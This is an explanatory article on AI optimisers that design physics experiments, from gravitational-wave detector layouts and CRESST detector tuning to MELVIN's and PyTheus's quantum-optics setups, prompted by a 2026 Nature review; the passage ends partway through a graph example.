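# AI systems that design physics experiments: the Nature review of September 2026 and the cases behind it

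## What the Nature review reports and the terms needed to follow it

In the automated design of physics experiments, a computer program works out what apparatus to build. Physicists usually have a stock of equipment, such as lasers, lenses, mirrors and detectors, and have traditionally relied on experience and intuition to decide which pieces to use, how to connect them and how to set each one. To use a design program, people describe the equipment and the goal in mathematical form, and the program searches for the arrangement that best reaches the goal in a simulation. Physicists still have to check the resulting plan, build the apparatus and run the experiment.

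On 2 September 2026, *Nature* published the review "Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence". According to *Sztuczna inteligencja pomoże projektować eksperymenty naukowe?*, a Polish news article on KopalniaWiedzy.pl, the review's authors include Mario Krenn and Jonathan Klimesch of the University of Tübingen, Lukas Heinrich of the Technical University of Munich, and Philipp Haslinger, who works on quantum technologies and electron microscopy. As a review, it surveys existing research by its authors and others and reports no new experiment.

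### The claim and the headlines

The University of Vienna's press release of 3 September 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, states the central claim that AI can propose experiments "in various areas of physics" that "enable more precise results than experiments designed by humans". Adrien (2026) makes a more guarded claim in *L’IA conçoit désormais des expériences de physique inattendues*, an article for the French site Techno-Science. It says that in several of the works the review covers, AI designs match or exceed the performance of specialists' designs, and that laboratories have since built some of the AI designs.

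"Match or exceed" includes cases where a program only matched human designs, and "several" leaves open how many of the surveyed searches produced no gain. The designs that laboratories built are also not necessarily the ones that beat the specialists. A layout can outperform every human design in simulation and never be built, and a laboratory can build a computer's proposal for a task that no human design had solved, which leaves no human solution to compare it with.

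Because the article is a survey, the evidence for its claim is in older papers. In one of the most fully documented, *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a program to search for new kinds of gravitational-wave detector almost three years before the review came out. Krenn is an author of both, so the review is partly an assessment of the field by people who helped create it. The Vienna release slightly obscures the fact that the article is a survey, because it opens with the news that an international team "has shown" how useful AI can be in designing experiments and only later mentions that the article presents the current state of the approach.

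Some of the coverage went much further. The American technology site HotHardware ran the headline *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined*. A user's blog post on the Russian technology site iXBT Live was titled *ИИ начал придумывать физические эксперименты, до которых не додумались бы люди* (2026; "AI has begun to devise physics experiments that people would not have thought of"). Both headlines replace a claim about measured performance with one about the limits of human imagination, which is much harder to test.

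Krenn's own writing gives the stronger claim some support. In an essay on philosophy and the automation of science, Krenn and Champion (2026) stated that his programs had found setups "that no human physicists could find", and that laboratories had carried out numerous experiments of this kind. The field began with such a case, when Krenn, then a student in Vienna, left a program running overnight on a problem that had defeated his research group. The group's failure shows that the problem was hard for that group at that time, but nobody knows whether another physicist would have found the answer a year later.

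HotHardware also described the review as a "study" in which researchers demonstrate new setups, then turned to the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory near Chicago. AI there adjusts the controls of Mu2e, an experiment that looks for the extremely rare transformation of a muon, a heavy relative of the electron, into an electron. People have already fixed the layout of Mu2e, meaning which components it contains and how they connect, and the software only looks for better settings. That work is useful, but the review is about programs that explore the form of the experiment itself, as Adrien explained.

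Quanta Magazine ran an earlier headline in July 2025, *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. "Work" means different things for different designs. Laboratories have run some of the quantum-optics designs, whereas the gravitational-wave layouts worked in simulation, and Krenn and colleagues presented them as candidates for future upgrades. Under the headline, Quanta adds that people are still "doing a lot of baby-sitting".

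### The fields and the long-term aim

Adrien listed areas in which researchers have already applied the method: quantum optics (experiments with single particles of light), particle detectors, antennas that pick up radio signals from neutrinos, and gravitational-wave detectors. KopalniaWiedzy.pl instead lists areas where the method is promising. These also include particle and gravitational-wave detectors, along with improvements to fusion reactors and, at Haslinger's suggestion, the use of quantum ideas in electron microscopy. One of those ideas is entanglement, a link between particles whose measurement results are correlated more strongly than classical physics allows. Haslinger reasons that a program has most to offer where human intuition fails and people have little experience, and that it might lead to new imaging methods there.

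Krenn and his team's larger ambition is to build a near-universal simulator of physics, according to the same Polish article. Today a design program depends on simulation software for its own field. Software that predicts how laser light behaves between mirrors cannot predict a neutrino's signal in an antenna, so each field needs its own design program. With a near-universal simulator, physicists could hand over the choice of apparatus, as they already do with long calculations, and keep for themselves the questions, the goals and the interpretation of the results. No such simulator exists yet, and the results so far come from specialised ones.

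### What every design program needs

In every field, people have to give the program four things: a stock of components, a simulator, an objective function and a set of constraints. Krenn and colleagues describe all four in detail for the gravitational-wave search, which makes it a good worked example.

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as the merger of two black holes. The LIGO observatory in the United States detects them with laser light. A beam splits in two, and the halves travel along two four-kilometre arms at right angles, then recombine. A passing wave stretches one arm while it shortens the other, which changes the recombined light. The relative change in length is called the strain. A detector's strain sensitivity is the smallest strain it can register at a given frequency.

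The **components** in this search were lasers, mirrors, beam splitters, detectors, one-way devices for routing light, and sources of "squeezed" light. Physicists squeeze light by reducing the quantum noise in one of its properties, which increases the noise in another. The program represents each component as a short list of numbers. A laser has a power and a phase, and a mirror has a mass, a phase and a transmission rate, which is the share of light it lets through. The empty space between two mirrors is also a component, described by its length.

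A **simulator** is a program that uses known physics to predict how a design would perform if built. Krenn and colleagues used Finesse, an open-source program for simulating interferometers, the family of instruments that includes LIGO. To imitate a gravitational wave, the simulation lengthens all the horizontal distances in a design while shortening the vertical ones, then does the reverse, and records how strongly the light at the output responds. It also calculates how much noise reaches the output. This includes quantum noise, which enters through every open port of the instrument, and noise from laser fluctuations, which the researchers set to the levels LIGO measured in its third observing run.

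A simulator covers only the physics built into it. The main comparisons in this search included quantum noise and laser noise. The researchers separately analysed thermal noise, which is the jitter of warm mirrors and their coatings. A score therefore leaves out any effects missing from the model that would act on a real instrument.

**Objective function.** An objective function is the formula, written by people, that gives each candidate design a score. Its core here is the ratio of the noise at the detector's output to the strength of the detector's response to a wave. The smaller this ratio, the fainter the wave the detector can register. The researchers had the program calculate the ratio at 100 frequencies across the range of interest because they found that with fewer, the search often produced "pathological solutions". A design scored at only five frequencies, for example, can score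 well but perform poorly between them.

The choice of frequency range is a scientific decision, and it affects which design the search finds, since a layout that excels in one band may be mediocre in another. Krenn and colleagues ran separate searches for four targets. The band from 10 to 30 hertz suits mergers of black holes left by the earliest stars, 200 to 1,000 hertz suits supernovae, and 800 to 3,000 hertz covers neutron star collisions and their aftermath. The fourth, a broad band from 20 to 5,000 hertz, corresponds to what LIGO looks for now.

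A **constraint** is a limit that a design must respect, such as size, cost, laser power or the available materials. Without constraints, a program would tend to recommend enormous lasers and perfect mirrors. Adrien pointed out that an excellent configuration on paper is of little interest if nobody can make it, or if it is too sensitive to real imperfections. In the detector search, no light path could exceed 4 kilometres, the length of LIGO's arms, and no suspended mirror could weigh more than 200 kilograms. Every optical element lost at least five millionths of the light that reached it. At most 2 kilowatts of light could pass through an element, and at most 3.5 megawatts could reflect from one.

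The program enforced these limits in two ways. Limits on a single setting, such as the mass of a mirror, narrowed the range of values it could try. Other limits applied to quantities that depend on the whole design and can be found only by simulating it, such as the power reaching a given mirror. For these, the researchers added a penalty to the objective function, so that a design that overloaded its mirrors lost more in penalties than it gained in sensitivity.

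### The baseline

The baseline is the human design that an AI-found design is compared with, and the size of a reported improvement depends heavily on how well the baseline has been optimised. Krenn and colleagues chose LIGO Voyager, a plan for a next-generation detector. They described it with more than 50 variables and had a computer optimise these extensively for each of the four frequency ranges, so that a new design could beat it only by having a better layout.

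In the lowest frequency range, the best new design was up to 9.5 times as sensitive as the original Voyager, but only up to 2.2 times as sensitive as the re-tuned one. Much of the larger figure therefore reflects better settings for an existing layout. Comparing the new design only with the original would have led readers to credit the new layout with gains that ordinary tuning can deliver. Voyager is itself a plan, so the comparison was between two simulated instruments under the same assumptions.

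### When the method can succeed

This approach does not suit every experiment. It suited the detector search because that problem had a huge number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective.

A search program is useful because the components can be connected in too many ways for an expert to check them all. Krenn and colleagues calculated that one laser, two detectors and four mirrors or beam splitters allow 3,000 layouts, and that ten elements allow more than 100 million. A person who spent one second on each of those would need over three years. Each layout also has settings to adjust, and with just two per element, a ten-element layout has 20 numbers to choose. Human designers have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible designs, which is the main reason to expect that better ones remain to be found.

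The simulator has to be reliable because a search program moves towards designs that score well, even when the score is wrong. If the simulator overestimates the performance of some odd arrangement, a long enough search is likely to find that arrangement and return it as a good design. The simulator also has to be fast because the program runs it again for every small change to a design. The detector search took roughly 1.5 million hours of processor time, or about 170 years on a single processor, and was feasible only because many processors worked in parallel. With a simulator a hundred times slower, the same search would have been impractical for most research groups.

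The requirement of a well-defined objective most limits what "AI designs experiments" can mean. The University of Vienna's release began by describing research as asking questions of the universe, with experiments that reveal something about the laws of nature. Nobody can write that aim as a formula, but a program can work on a goal that can be written as one, such as registering the smallest possible strain between 10 and 30 hertz. Before the search starts, someone has already decided that gravitational waves are worth detecting, that those frequencies are the interesting ones and that sensitivity is the right measure of success. The program takes over the step from a precise question to an apparatus, which is difficult and valuable but only one part of what experimental physicists do.

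### Optimisers and chatbots

Most of the AI programs in this field are optimisers, software that repeatedly changes a set of numbers to improve a score. They work differently from a chatbot, which would respond to a physicist's typed request for a design.

Urania, the program behind the detector search, is typical. It starts with a pool of thousands of designs, many with entirely random settings. It picks designs from the pool, favouring those with better scores, and calculates which small changes to each design's settings would improve its score fastest. It makes those changes, runs the simulator again and repeats the process until the score stops improving. It occasionally removes components that contribute nothing. A search of this kind gets its physics from the simulator and can begin without a database of feasible experiments, although KopalniaWiedzy.pl mentions a large one to which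 the algorithm has access.

An optimiser of this sort cannot invent facts the way a chatbot can, because it scores every design by running it through the simulator. It outputs a list of components and settings with a score but no explanation, so physicists then have to find out why the design works.

One of the more recent projects is an exception. Sören Arlt, Krenn and others used a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to write computer code that generates whole families of quantum experiments. They aimed to make the solutions easier for people to understand. The University of Tübingen announced the work in February 2026 in *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics*.

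## Searching over the layout of an experiment instead of tuning its settings

Parameter tuning means finding the best numerical settings for an experiment whose layout people have already fixed. In structure search, a program chooses the layout as well. An experiment with two knobs and a hundred useful positions on each has 10,000 combinations, and a computer can try them all. Once the program can also change the parts, the number of possibilities grows much faster.

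### How many layouts there are

In *Towards an Artificial Muse for new ideas in Physics*, the slides for a talk in Copenhagen, Krenn (2025) wrote that three lasers, three beam splitters and three detectors allow 1,000 combinations, and that five of each allow 81,000. The slides don't explain how he counted them beyond the words "without symmetry", which could mean that he counted mirror-image layouts once or that he ignored symmetry altogether. The figures are therefore mainly useful for showing how quickly the number of combinations grows, since six extra components multiply it by 81.

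For gravitational-wave detectors, Krenn and colleagues counted the layouts possible with one laser, two detectors and a given number of mirrors or beam splitters. Three such elements allow 3,420 layouts. Of these, 840 use two beam splitters and one mirror. Each splitter can face one of two ways, which gives 4 combinations. The first splitter has to stand in the laser beam, the second can go into any of the 3 paths that leave the first, and the mirror can go on any of 7 stretches of path. There are 10 ways to put two detectors at the five open ends, which gives 4 × 3 × 7 × 10 = 840. Three splitters without a mirror give another 2,520 layouts, and one splitter with two mirrors gives 60.

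With five elements the total is 2,598,330. The same paper's figure of 3,000 layouts for four elements excludes the placement of detectors. With two detectors included, the rule gives 89,160 layouts for four elements.

This count is only a rough guide. It includes many layouts that would perform identically or be useless, and it leaves out layouts in which separate paths meet again at another splitter, such as the simple interferometer in the worked example below.

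The number of possible configurations is even larger in quantum optics. In *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments*, Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger (2020) considered an optical table with six light paths and a toolbox of twelve parts, which gives 120 choices for each placement. An experiment with 15 parts then has 120¹⁵, or about 10³¹, configurations.

Layouts are harder to search than settings because a program cannot change them gradually. A small change in a setting usually causes a small change in the score, so a program can improve the settings step by step. Programs routinely tune twenty settings this way, even though ten values for each already give 10²⁰ combinations. A mirror, however, is either in the layout or not, and the score of one layout may be little help in predicting the score of the next.

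### A case of tuning: the CRESST detectors

CRESST is a search for dark matter in the Gran Sasso underground laboratory in Italy. Each detector is a crystal with a thin superconducting film on it, cooled to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. A particle that hits the crystal warms it slightly, which makes the film's electrical resistance jump. This works only if the film is in the narrow range between its superconducting and normal states. To keep it there, the operators adjust two settings: the current through a small heater and the "bias" current through the film itself.

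The best values differ even between detectors of the same make. According to TU Wien's *The World’s Most Sensitive Experiment Is Controlled by AI*, the team usually set aside an afternoon to tune each detector, and it often took longer. *The CRESST experiment* (2025) describes plans to expand from 24 working readout channels to 288, and tuning by hand is impractical at that scale.

Angloher, Banik and colleagues (2023) automated the task in *Optimal operation of cryogenic calorimeters through deep reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, a software agent repeatedly observes a system, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and so learns a policy, a rule that gives the next action for each observation. At CRESST, the control system injects a test pulse of heat and measures the height of the resulting signal and the noise around it. The agent then sets new values for the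 two currents. The reward is the negative of the noise divided by the pulse height, so it is highest when the detector has little noise and a strong response.

The researchers chose a method that learns sequences of actions because the bias current also warms the film, so the same two values can leave the film in different states depending on the order in which the operator changed them. The operator therefore needs to know both the best pair of values and the sequence of changes for reaching it.

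Angloher and colleagues first trained agents on simulated versions of three detectors. With well-chosen training options, these agents matched the settings human experts had found. In February 2023 the team connected the software to the real detectors. All six final runs converged within about an hour and a half, faster than most experts, but the settings were slightly worse than the experts' benchmark.

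The team chose reliable convergence over the best possible result. Its agents kept a fixed amount of randomness in their actions, so they could not settle exactly on the best point. Noise conditions may also have changed since the experts set the benchmark. Still, a team member's remark in the TU Wien article that the method scales "without any loss of quality" fits the simulations better than the live runs.

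Simpler methods remain practical when there are only two settings. *Sensitivity enhancement techniques for cryogenic calorimeters in the NUCLEUS experiment* (2026) describes software for similar detectors in a neutrino experiment. The software steps through a fixed grid of heater and bias values, holds each heater setting for four minutes and looks for a stable point with a high signal-to-noise ratio. This approach would not be feasible with fifty settings. Both programs only tune settings and cannot change the layout, for example by moving the heater or adding a second film to the crystal.

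### The main search methods

**Random assembly** is the simplest way to search over layouts. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes MELVIN, a quantum optics program that uses this method. MELVIN places parts from a toolbox at random in the available light paths, calculates the quantum state the arrangement would produce and checks it against human-written criteria. It discards arrangements that fail and starts again. When one passes, MELVIN removes superfluous parts and reports the design.

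In one task with about 10¹⁵ possible configurations, MELVIN found 51 different experiments in roughly 150 hours on a laptop. Even at a thousand designs a second, it would have tested fewer than one in a million of the possibilities. Random assembly can therefore work only if acceptable designs are fairly common. The researchers made them more common by writing broad criteria that accepted any state they could easily convert into the one they wanted. In one example, this gave the program more than two million times as many targets. They also had the program run quick checks first, such as whether light from the two sources mixes at all, to reject hopeless arrangements before the slow calculation.

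MELVIN can also store a successful design as a new part in its toolbox. In a second task, with four kinds of target, it ran for 250 hours without storing designs and found none for two of the targets. When it could store them, it found designs for all four, taking at most three and a half hours on average for each.

**Evolutionary algorithms** build on partial successes. The program scores a population of random designs and keeps the best. It then makes altered copies, for example by swapping a part or shifting a setting, and repeats the process with the new generation. The survey by Krenn and colleagues describes Tachikoma, a program of this type for designing precise optical measurements. In simulation, it found several setups that more than doubled the precision of the best practical alternative known at the time. The method needs no slope and can handle parts and settings together, but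 it needs many simulations because most random alterations make a design worse.

**Reinforcement learning** can also produce layouts if each action adds a part. In *Physics Instrument Design with Reinforcement Learning* (Qasim, Owen and Serra, 2024), an agent lays out a particle detector one layer at a time, choosing the distance to the next layer and its type. It stops when the design is complete or the budget runs out. A simulation scores the whole detector only after the agent stops.

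Reinforcement learning produces a policy for building designs that researchers may be able to reuse on related problems. Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, reviewed the evidence across particle physics and found the method most useful where a task recurs often and the simulator is fast, or where decisions have to be very quick. The fact that a design is built step by step is not enough reason to choose reinforcement learning. In quantum optics, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light reports that a reinforcement-learning program from 2018 was no faster than MELVIN, although it learned to simplify its setups.

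**Bayesian optimisation** suits problems in which each test takes a lot of time or computing. After a few initial tests, the program fits a statistical model that gives every untried design a predicted score and an uncertainty. It picks a design whose predicted score is high, or uncertain enough that the real score could be high, then tests it, updates the model and chooses again. This can save many simulations when there are only a few settings. With many settings, the model needs far more tests before its predictions are useful, and Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, note that such methods "do not scale well".

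**Gradient descent** follows the slope of the score, changing all the settings slightly at each step, as Urania does in the gravitational-wave search. An ordinary simulator returns only the score, so the program has to find the slope by changing one setting at a time and rerunning the simulation. For a design with 100 settings, that takes about 100 extra simulations per step. A differentiable simulator also calculates the slopes, which avoids most of that extra work.

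Where no differentiable simulator exists, researchers can train a surrogate model, a neural network that imitates the slow simulator, and use its gradients to improve the design. The network's predictions can be badly wrong for designs unlike its training examples. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues, who trained surrogates on interferometers, therefore check the resulting designs with the original simulator and add the corrected results to the training data.

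### Turning a choice of parts into a choice of numbers

Gradient descent is efficient, but it needs a smooth path from one design to the next, and adding or removing a part is an abrupt change. The search therefore starts with a setup that contains more parts than the final experiment should need. Each part has a setting that can cancel its effect. A mirror that lets all light through, for example, has the same effect as no mirror. The program optimises all the settings together, and afterwards people or software remove the parts that no longer have an effect.

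A small interferometer shows how this works. One beam splitter divides a laser beam between two paths, and a second recombines the light in front of a detector. If one path becomes slightly longer, the light waves arrive out of step and the brightness at the detector changes. The stronger this response, the better the instrument. R1 and R2 are the reflectivities of the splitters, meaning the shares of light that they reflect. At the most sensitive working point, and without losses, the signal slope is

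S = 2√(R1(1−R1)R2(1−R2))

S is the change in detected light, as a share of the laser's output, per radian of shift between the two waves. One radian is about a sixth of a wavelength.

With R1 = 0.1 and R2 = 0.2, the product under the root is 0.09 × 0.16 = 0.0144, and its square root is 0.12, so the slope S is 0.24. The expression R(1−R) is largest when R is one half, so ordinary tuning would set R1 = R2 = 0.5 and reach the best possible slope, 0.5.

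Now suppose that the starting setup has a third splitter just before the detector, which diverts a share R3 of the light to a place where nothing uses it. The signal slope becomes

S = 2√(R1(1−R1)R2(1−R2)) × (1−R3)

If R3 starts at 0.5, S is only 0.12. The program calculates how fast S changes with each reflectivity and gets about +0.53 for R1, +0.23 for R2 and −0.24 for R3, so it should raise the first two and lower the third. If it changes each by a tenth of these amounts, R1 rises to 0.153 and R2 to 0.223, while R3 falls to 0.476. S improves to about 0.157.

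Further steps take R1 and R2 to 0.5 and R3 to zero. Lowering R3 helps at any values of R1 and R2 that give some signal. At R3 = 0 the third splitter has no effect on the light, so a builder can leave it out. By changing only three numbers, the program has found that the layout needs two splitters instead of three.

In practice, a search may stop just short of zero, for example at R3 = 0.002, where S is 0.499. To prune the leftover part, the software sets R3 to exactly zero and reruns the simulation. S rises to 0.5, so the software deletes the part. If it applies the same test to the first splitter, S drops to zero, so that splitter stays. Krenn and colleagues pruned their oversized gravitational-wave interferometer in this way. They pushed the transmission of each optical element to its maximum or minimum, kept the change if sensitivity barely fell, and then optimised the remaining settings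 again.

The objective function determines which parts are unnecessary. If it had also rewarded continuously monitoring the laser's power, the search might have kept the third splitter, because the diverted light would have had a use.

The idea also works for experiments that don't resemble a grid of mirrors. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Quantum Technologies* (2022) explains how to draw quantum-optics experiments as graphs, in which points stand for light paths and each line between them stands for a pair of photons. Each line has an adjustable weight, and a line with zero weight drops out of the experiment. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light reports that Theseus, its program based on such graphs, was orders of magnitude faster than earlier approaches.

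A program can also start with too few parts and add more. The 2020 survey describes a method from physicist Peng Xue's group, in which the program starts with a single block of optical parts that has eight adjustable settings. It optimises these and adds another block only if the result is still too far from the target. Three blocks were enough for an experiment on copying quantum states, which the group then built. This method keeps the early optimisations small, but the program can only make chains of the same block.

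### Why a search can still fail

The two-splitter interferometer's signal has a single peak, and following the slope upward leads there from almost any starting point. It fails, however, if both reflectivities start at zero. Changing either one alone then leaves the signal at zero, so a program that adjusts one setting at a time detects no improvement.

Larger problems usually have many peaks. A program that only follows the slope will stop at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse, even though a much better design exists elsewhere. Common remedies are to keep a large pool of designs, as Urania does, and to add a little noise to the settings. These measures improve the odds, but they cannot prove that the best design found is the best possible. The CRESST agents faced a related danger despite having only two settings. Angloher and colleagues say the main risk is that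 an agent never finds the small region in which the film works at all.

The other obstacle is simulation time, which an oversized setup increases because there are more slopes to calculate and each simulation takes longer. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues measured this by optimising interferometers of different sizes to the same sensitivity, using only the ordinary simulator. With 29 settings, the search took 70 minutes and 5.5 million simulations. With 169 settings, about six times as many, it took 25.6 million simulations and more than 32 hours, almost 28 times as long.

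### A difference of degree

Qasim and colleagues object that gradient and Bayesian methods can only adjust parameters that someone has already defined. They point to LHCb, a particle detector at CERN, whose designers removed the tracking stations at the magnet in the early 2000s to save money. This improved the detector because particles had less material to scatter from. They think gradient methods could not have found that solution.

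This is right if the model treats every station as fixed. If the amount of material in each station were a setting that could fall to zero, a search could in principle have removed the stations, just as it removed the third splitter. The objection is stronger for additions. At NA62, another CERN experiment, physicists installed an extra calorimeter, a device that measures the energy of particles, after finding during operation that it would help reject unwanted events. A search of an oversized setup could have found that improvement only if the setup already included a calorimeter in roughly that place.

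Blending can also produce designs that can't be built. A detector layer that is 40 per cent one material and 60 per cent another may exist only in the simulation, and rounding it to a single material can spoil the design. Fading a beam splitter avoids this problem because a laboratory could in principle obtain one with any reflectivity between zero and one.

Every structure search works within limits that people set. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues fixed the size of the grid, the orientation of the beam splitters and the position of the detector before the optimisation began, so strictly speaking their program only tuned numbers. MELVIN is freer, but it too can use only the parts and light paths that people give it. Ordinary tuning begins to turn into structure search once a mirror's transmission can rise to 100 per cent, because a mirror that transmits all the light is effectively absent. To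 judge how far a program went beyond tuning, it helps to ask which parts it could have removed, added or reconnected.

The choice of starting setup also affects comparisons with human designs. Krenn and colleagues showed that, with the right settings, their oversized interferometer can reproduce the layout of LIGO Voyager, the human design they wanted to beat. The best design within such a setup must therefore score at least as well as the human one under the same limits. Simulations are still needed to determine whether a search finds that design and how much better it is.

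## Quantum-optics experiments designed by MELVIN and PyTheus and built in the laboratory

In late 2013 a group of physicists in Vienna wanted to entangle three photons in a way nobody had yet managed. Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* reports that three experimentalists and one theorist spent weeks drawing setups on blackboards and calculating what each would produce. None of the setups worked. Krenn later said in the University of Vienna's *Quantum experiments designed by machines* (2016) that the group ended up trying random arrangements, which a computer can do thousands of times faster.

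He first wrote a program that only calculated the output of a setup he gave it. He then added a list of laboratory components and had the program, which became MELVIN, combine them itself. According to the University of Vienna, the programming took only a few hours, and the first overnight run produced a proposed solution.

### The state the group wanted

Experimenters usually produce entangled photons by shining a laser through a crystal. Very occasionally, one laser photon turns into a pair of photons of lower energy. Nobody can predict when this will happen, so experimenters keep only the events in which every detector registers a photon.

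The Vienna group stored information in the twist of the photons. The wavefront of a light beam can wind around the beam's axis like a corkscrew, and a whole number describes this twist: 0 for none, 1 and −1 for a single twist in either direction, and so on. Twist offers as many levels as the equipment can handle, whereas polarisation has only two, such as horizontal and vertical. The two photons of a pair have opposite twists, so a crystal produces the combinations (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in superposition.

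The target was the state

(|000⟩ + |111⟩ + |222⟩)/√3

Each digit stands for the level of one photon. If a measurement finds one photon in level 2, the other two will be in level 2 as well, and each of the three outcomes has a probability of one third. This is a three-level version of the GHZ state, named after Daniel Greenberger, Michael Horne and Anton Zeilinger, who described the two-level version in 1989. GHZ states interest physicists because quantum theory's predictions about them contradict any theory in which particles have fixed properties and influences travel no faster than light. These predictions are definite, whereas the contradiction with two entangled particles is only statistical.

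People had designed the two-level experiment themselves. In *Observation of three-photon Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger entanglement*, physicists started with two entangled pairs and detected one photon in a way that erased any sign of which pair it came from, which left the other three entangled. By 2017 laboratories had extended two-level states to ten photons and 14 ions. Erhard, Malik and colleagues (2017) explain in *Experimental GHZ Entanglement beyond Qubits* that a general recipe existed for adding particles but none for adding levels. Their attempts to use the symmetries of the state, or to extend the two-level experiments, had failed.

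### How MELVIN calculates and tests a setup

For the three-photon problem, Krenn and colleagues gave MELVIN beam splitters, mirrors, prisms, holograms that add a fixed amount of twist, and parity sorters that separate even twists from odd ones. MELVIN placed these at random in six light paths, two of them empty and four coming from two crystals, then calculated the resulting state and tested it.

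The program treats each part as a rule for rewriting a formula. Under the rule for a beam splitter, a photon passes straight through with amplitude 1/√2 or reflects with amplitude i/√2, where i is the square root of −1. An amplitude is a number whose squared size gives a probability. Reflection also reverses the photon's twist.

Suppose one photon with twist 3 and another with twist −3 enter a beam splitter from different sides. The photons can leave by different exits in two ways. If both pass through, the combined amplitude is (1/√2)² = ½. If both reflect, it is (i/√2)² = −½. Reflection reverses the twists, so the two cases have the same outcome and their amplitudes add up to zero. The photons therefore always leave by the same exit. This is the Hong-Ou-Mandel effect, and MELVIN gets it just by multiplying out the formula.

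The test uses three numbers, one for each photon, that count the levels in which that photon is entangled with the other two. The target state has (3, 3, 3). MELVIN also found lopsided states such as (10, 6, 5), for which the researchers knew of no setup.

### Why the three-level setup works

The solution needs few parts beyond the crystals and detectors. The first crystal sends photons into paths A and B, and the second sends photons into C and D. Each pair has three possible combinations of twists, so two pairs have nine. The final state should contain only three of these.

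A parity sorter joins paths B and C. It sends the two photons to separate detectors only if their twists are both even or both odd, which removes four of the nine combinations. In path A, a mirror and a component that adds two units of twist together change 0 to 2 and −1 to 3, but leave 1 as it is. A beam splitter then mixes A with B. The detector in A accepts only photons in an equal superposition of twists 0 and −1. The five remaining combinations then behave as follows.

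| Twists in A and B | Twists in C and D | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Stays, leaving twists 2, 0, 0 in B, C, D |
| −1, 1 | −1, 1 | Stays, leaving 3, 1, 1 |
| 1, −1 | 1, −1 | Stays, leaving −1, −1, −1 |
| −1, 1 | 1, −1 | Drops out, because the photon in A never has an accepted twist |
| 1, −1 | −1, 1 | Drops out, because two amplitudes cancel at the beam splitter |

Relabelling twist 2 as 0 and twist 3 as 1 in path B gives all three photons the same label in every remaining case. They are then in the target state, with levels 0, 1 and −1.

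Path D goes to its detector without mixing with any other path. Krenn and colleagues found the same feature in 50 of MELVIN's 51 experiments and worked out the reason for it. Both photon pairs sometimes come from the same crystal, which would spoil the state. If both come from the first crystal, no photon reaches D. If both come from the second, two photons go into D, leaving only two for the other three detectors. Either way, at least one detector registers no photon, so the experimenters discard the event.

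An unmixed path makes the layout asymmetric, although the target state is symmetric in all three photons. Zeilinger, who led the group, said in the 2016 release that people intuitively look for setups with the same symmetry as the state they want. That habit may explain why the group had missed this layout.

### What the Vienna laboratory measured

Erhard and colleagues built the setup and published the result in *Nature Photonics* in 2018. In 378 hours, they recorded 1,652 events in which all four detectors registered a photon, or fewer than five an hour.

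They judged the result by its fidelity, the overlap between the measured state and the ideal one, which is 100 per cent for a perfect match. They needed a fidelity above two thirds to show that all three levels took part, because no state in which even one photon is entangled in only two levels can exceed that limit. The two-level state (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2, for example, has a fidelity of exactly two thirds with the three-level target. The measured fidelity was 75.2 ± 2.9 per cent, about three standard deviations above the limit. Because the measurement took so long, the team subtracted an estimate of accidental coincidences before calculating this figure.

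Most of the shortfall from 100 per cent comes from imperfect equipment. For example, the cancellation at the beam splitter should have been complete but removed only 83.4 per cent of the unwanted events. The layout worked as MELVIN had calculated and produced the first three-photon GHZ state with three levels per photon.

The team did not carry out the test that makes GHZ states interesting, but calculated that a state of this quality would give a value of 6.26 ± 0.25. Theories with fixed properties and no faster-than-light influence allow at most 6, and a perfect state would give 9. The margin above 6 is about one standard deviation, which is too small for a convincing test, and the team suggested using better photon sources to widen it.

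The goal of MELVIN's second task was to move photons through a cycle of levels, so that level 1 becomes level 2, level 2 becomes level 3 and level 3 becomes level 1. Erhard and colleagues report that laboratories have also demonstrated transformations of this kind that the program found.

### The solution that looked like a mistake

In early 2016 Krenn was looking at another MELVIN result. The program could use two crystals, each producing photon pairs entangled in three levels. He expected that combining them would give at most 3 × 3 = 9 levels, but one rare setup produced much stronger entanglement than all the others. "My program has a bug because the solution cannot exist," he remembers thinking, according to Scientific American.

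The explanation was a technique from the early 1990s. In a 1994 version by Zeilinger and colleagues, both photons from one crystal travel through a second crystal, which can also produce a pair. The paths of the two possible pairs overlap exactly, so nothing reveals which crystal produced a detected pair, and the amplitudes of the two possibilities add.

Suppose each crystal alone would produce 1,000 pairs a second. If the two amplitudes are in step, the total amplitude doubles and the rate, which is proportional to its square, rises to 4,000. If they are exactly out of step, the rate falls to zero. Experimenters can switch between the two cases by slightly lengthening one path between the crystals.

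MELVIN's design placed two crystals inside an interferometer, where they acted like a larger number of crystals with overlapping paths. Krenn had not given the program this technique. Once the researchers understood the setup, they could extend the idea, which they call path identity, to more photons and more levels. *Many-Particle Interferometry and Entanglement by Path Identity* (2018) describes a general scheme for switching between two entangled states without touching the entangled photons.

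A Chinese team led by Lan-Tian Feng, working with Krenn, later put four photon-pair sources with overlapping paths on one chip, where interference can make four-photon events appear or vanish. The team collected data for more than 16 hours. On an optical table, the measurement could have been spoiled if one component had drifted by a thousandth of a hair's width.

Scientific American also reports that Krenn's group needed days or weeks to understand MELVIN's results. Path identity helped with this problem too, because it led the group to a simpler way of describing experiments.

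### Experiments as graphs

PyTheus, an open-source program that Krenn's group released in 2022, uses the same kind of graph as Theseus. The graph's points (vertices) are photon paths, and its lines (edges) are photon-pair sources. An edge's weight is the amplitude for producing a pair, and its colour gives the photons' levels (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2022, *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus*).

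A four-photon example shows how to read such a graph. The paths are a, b, c and d, and the target is the two-level state (|0000⟩ + |1111⟩)/√2. The starting graph has six edges, each with a weight of 0.1:

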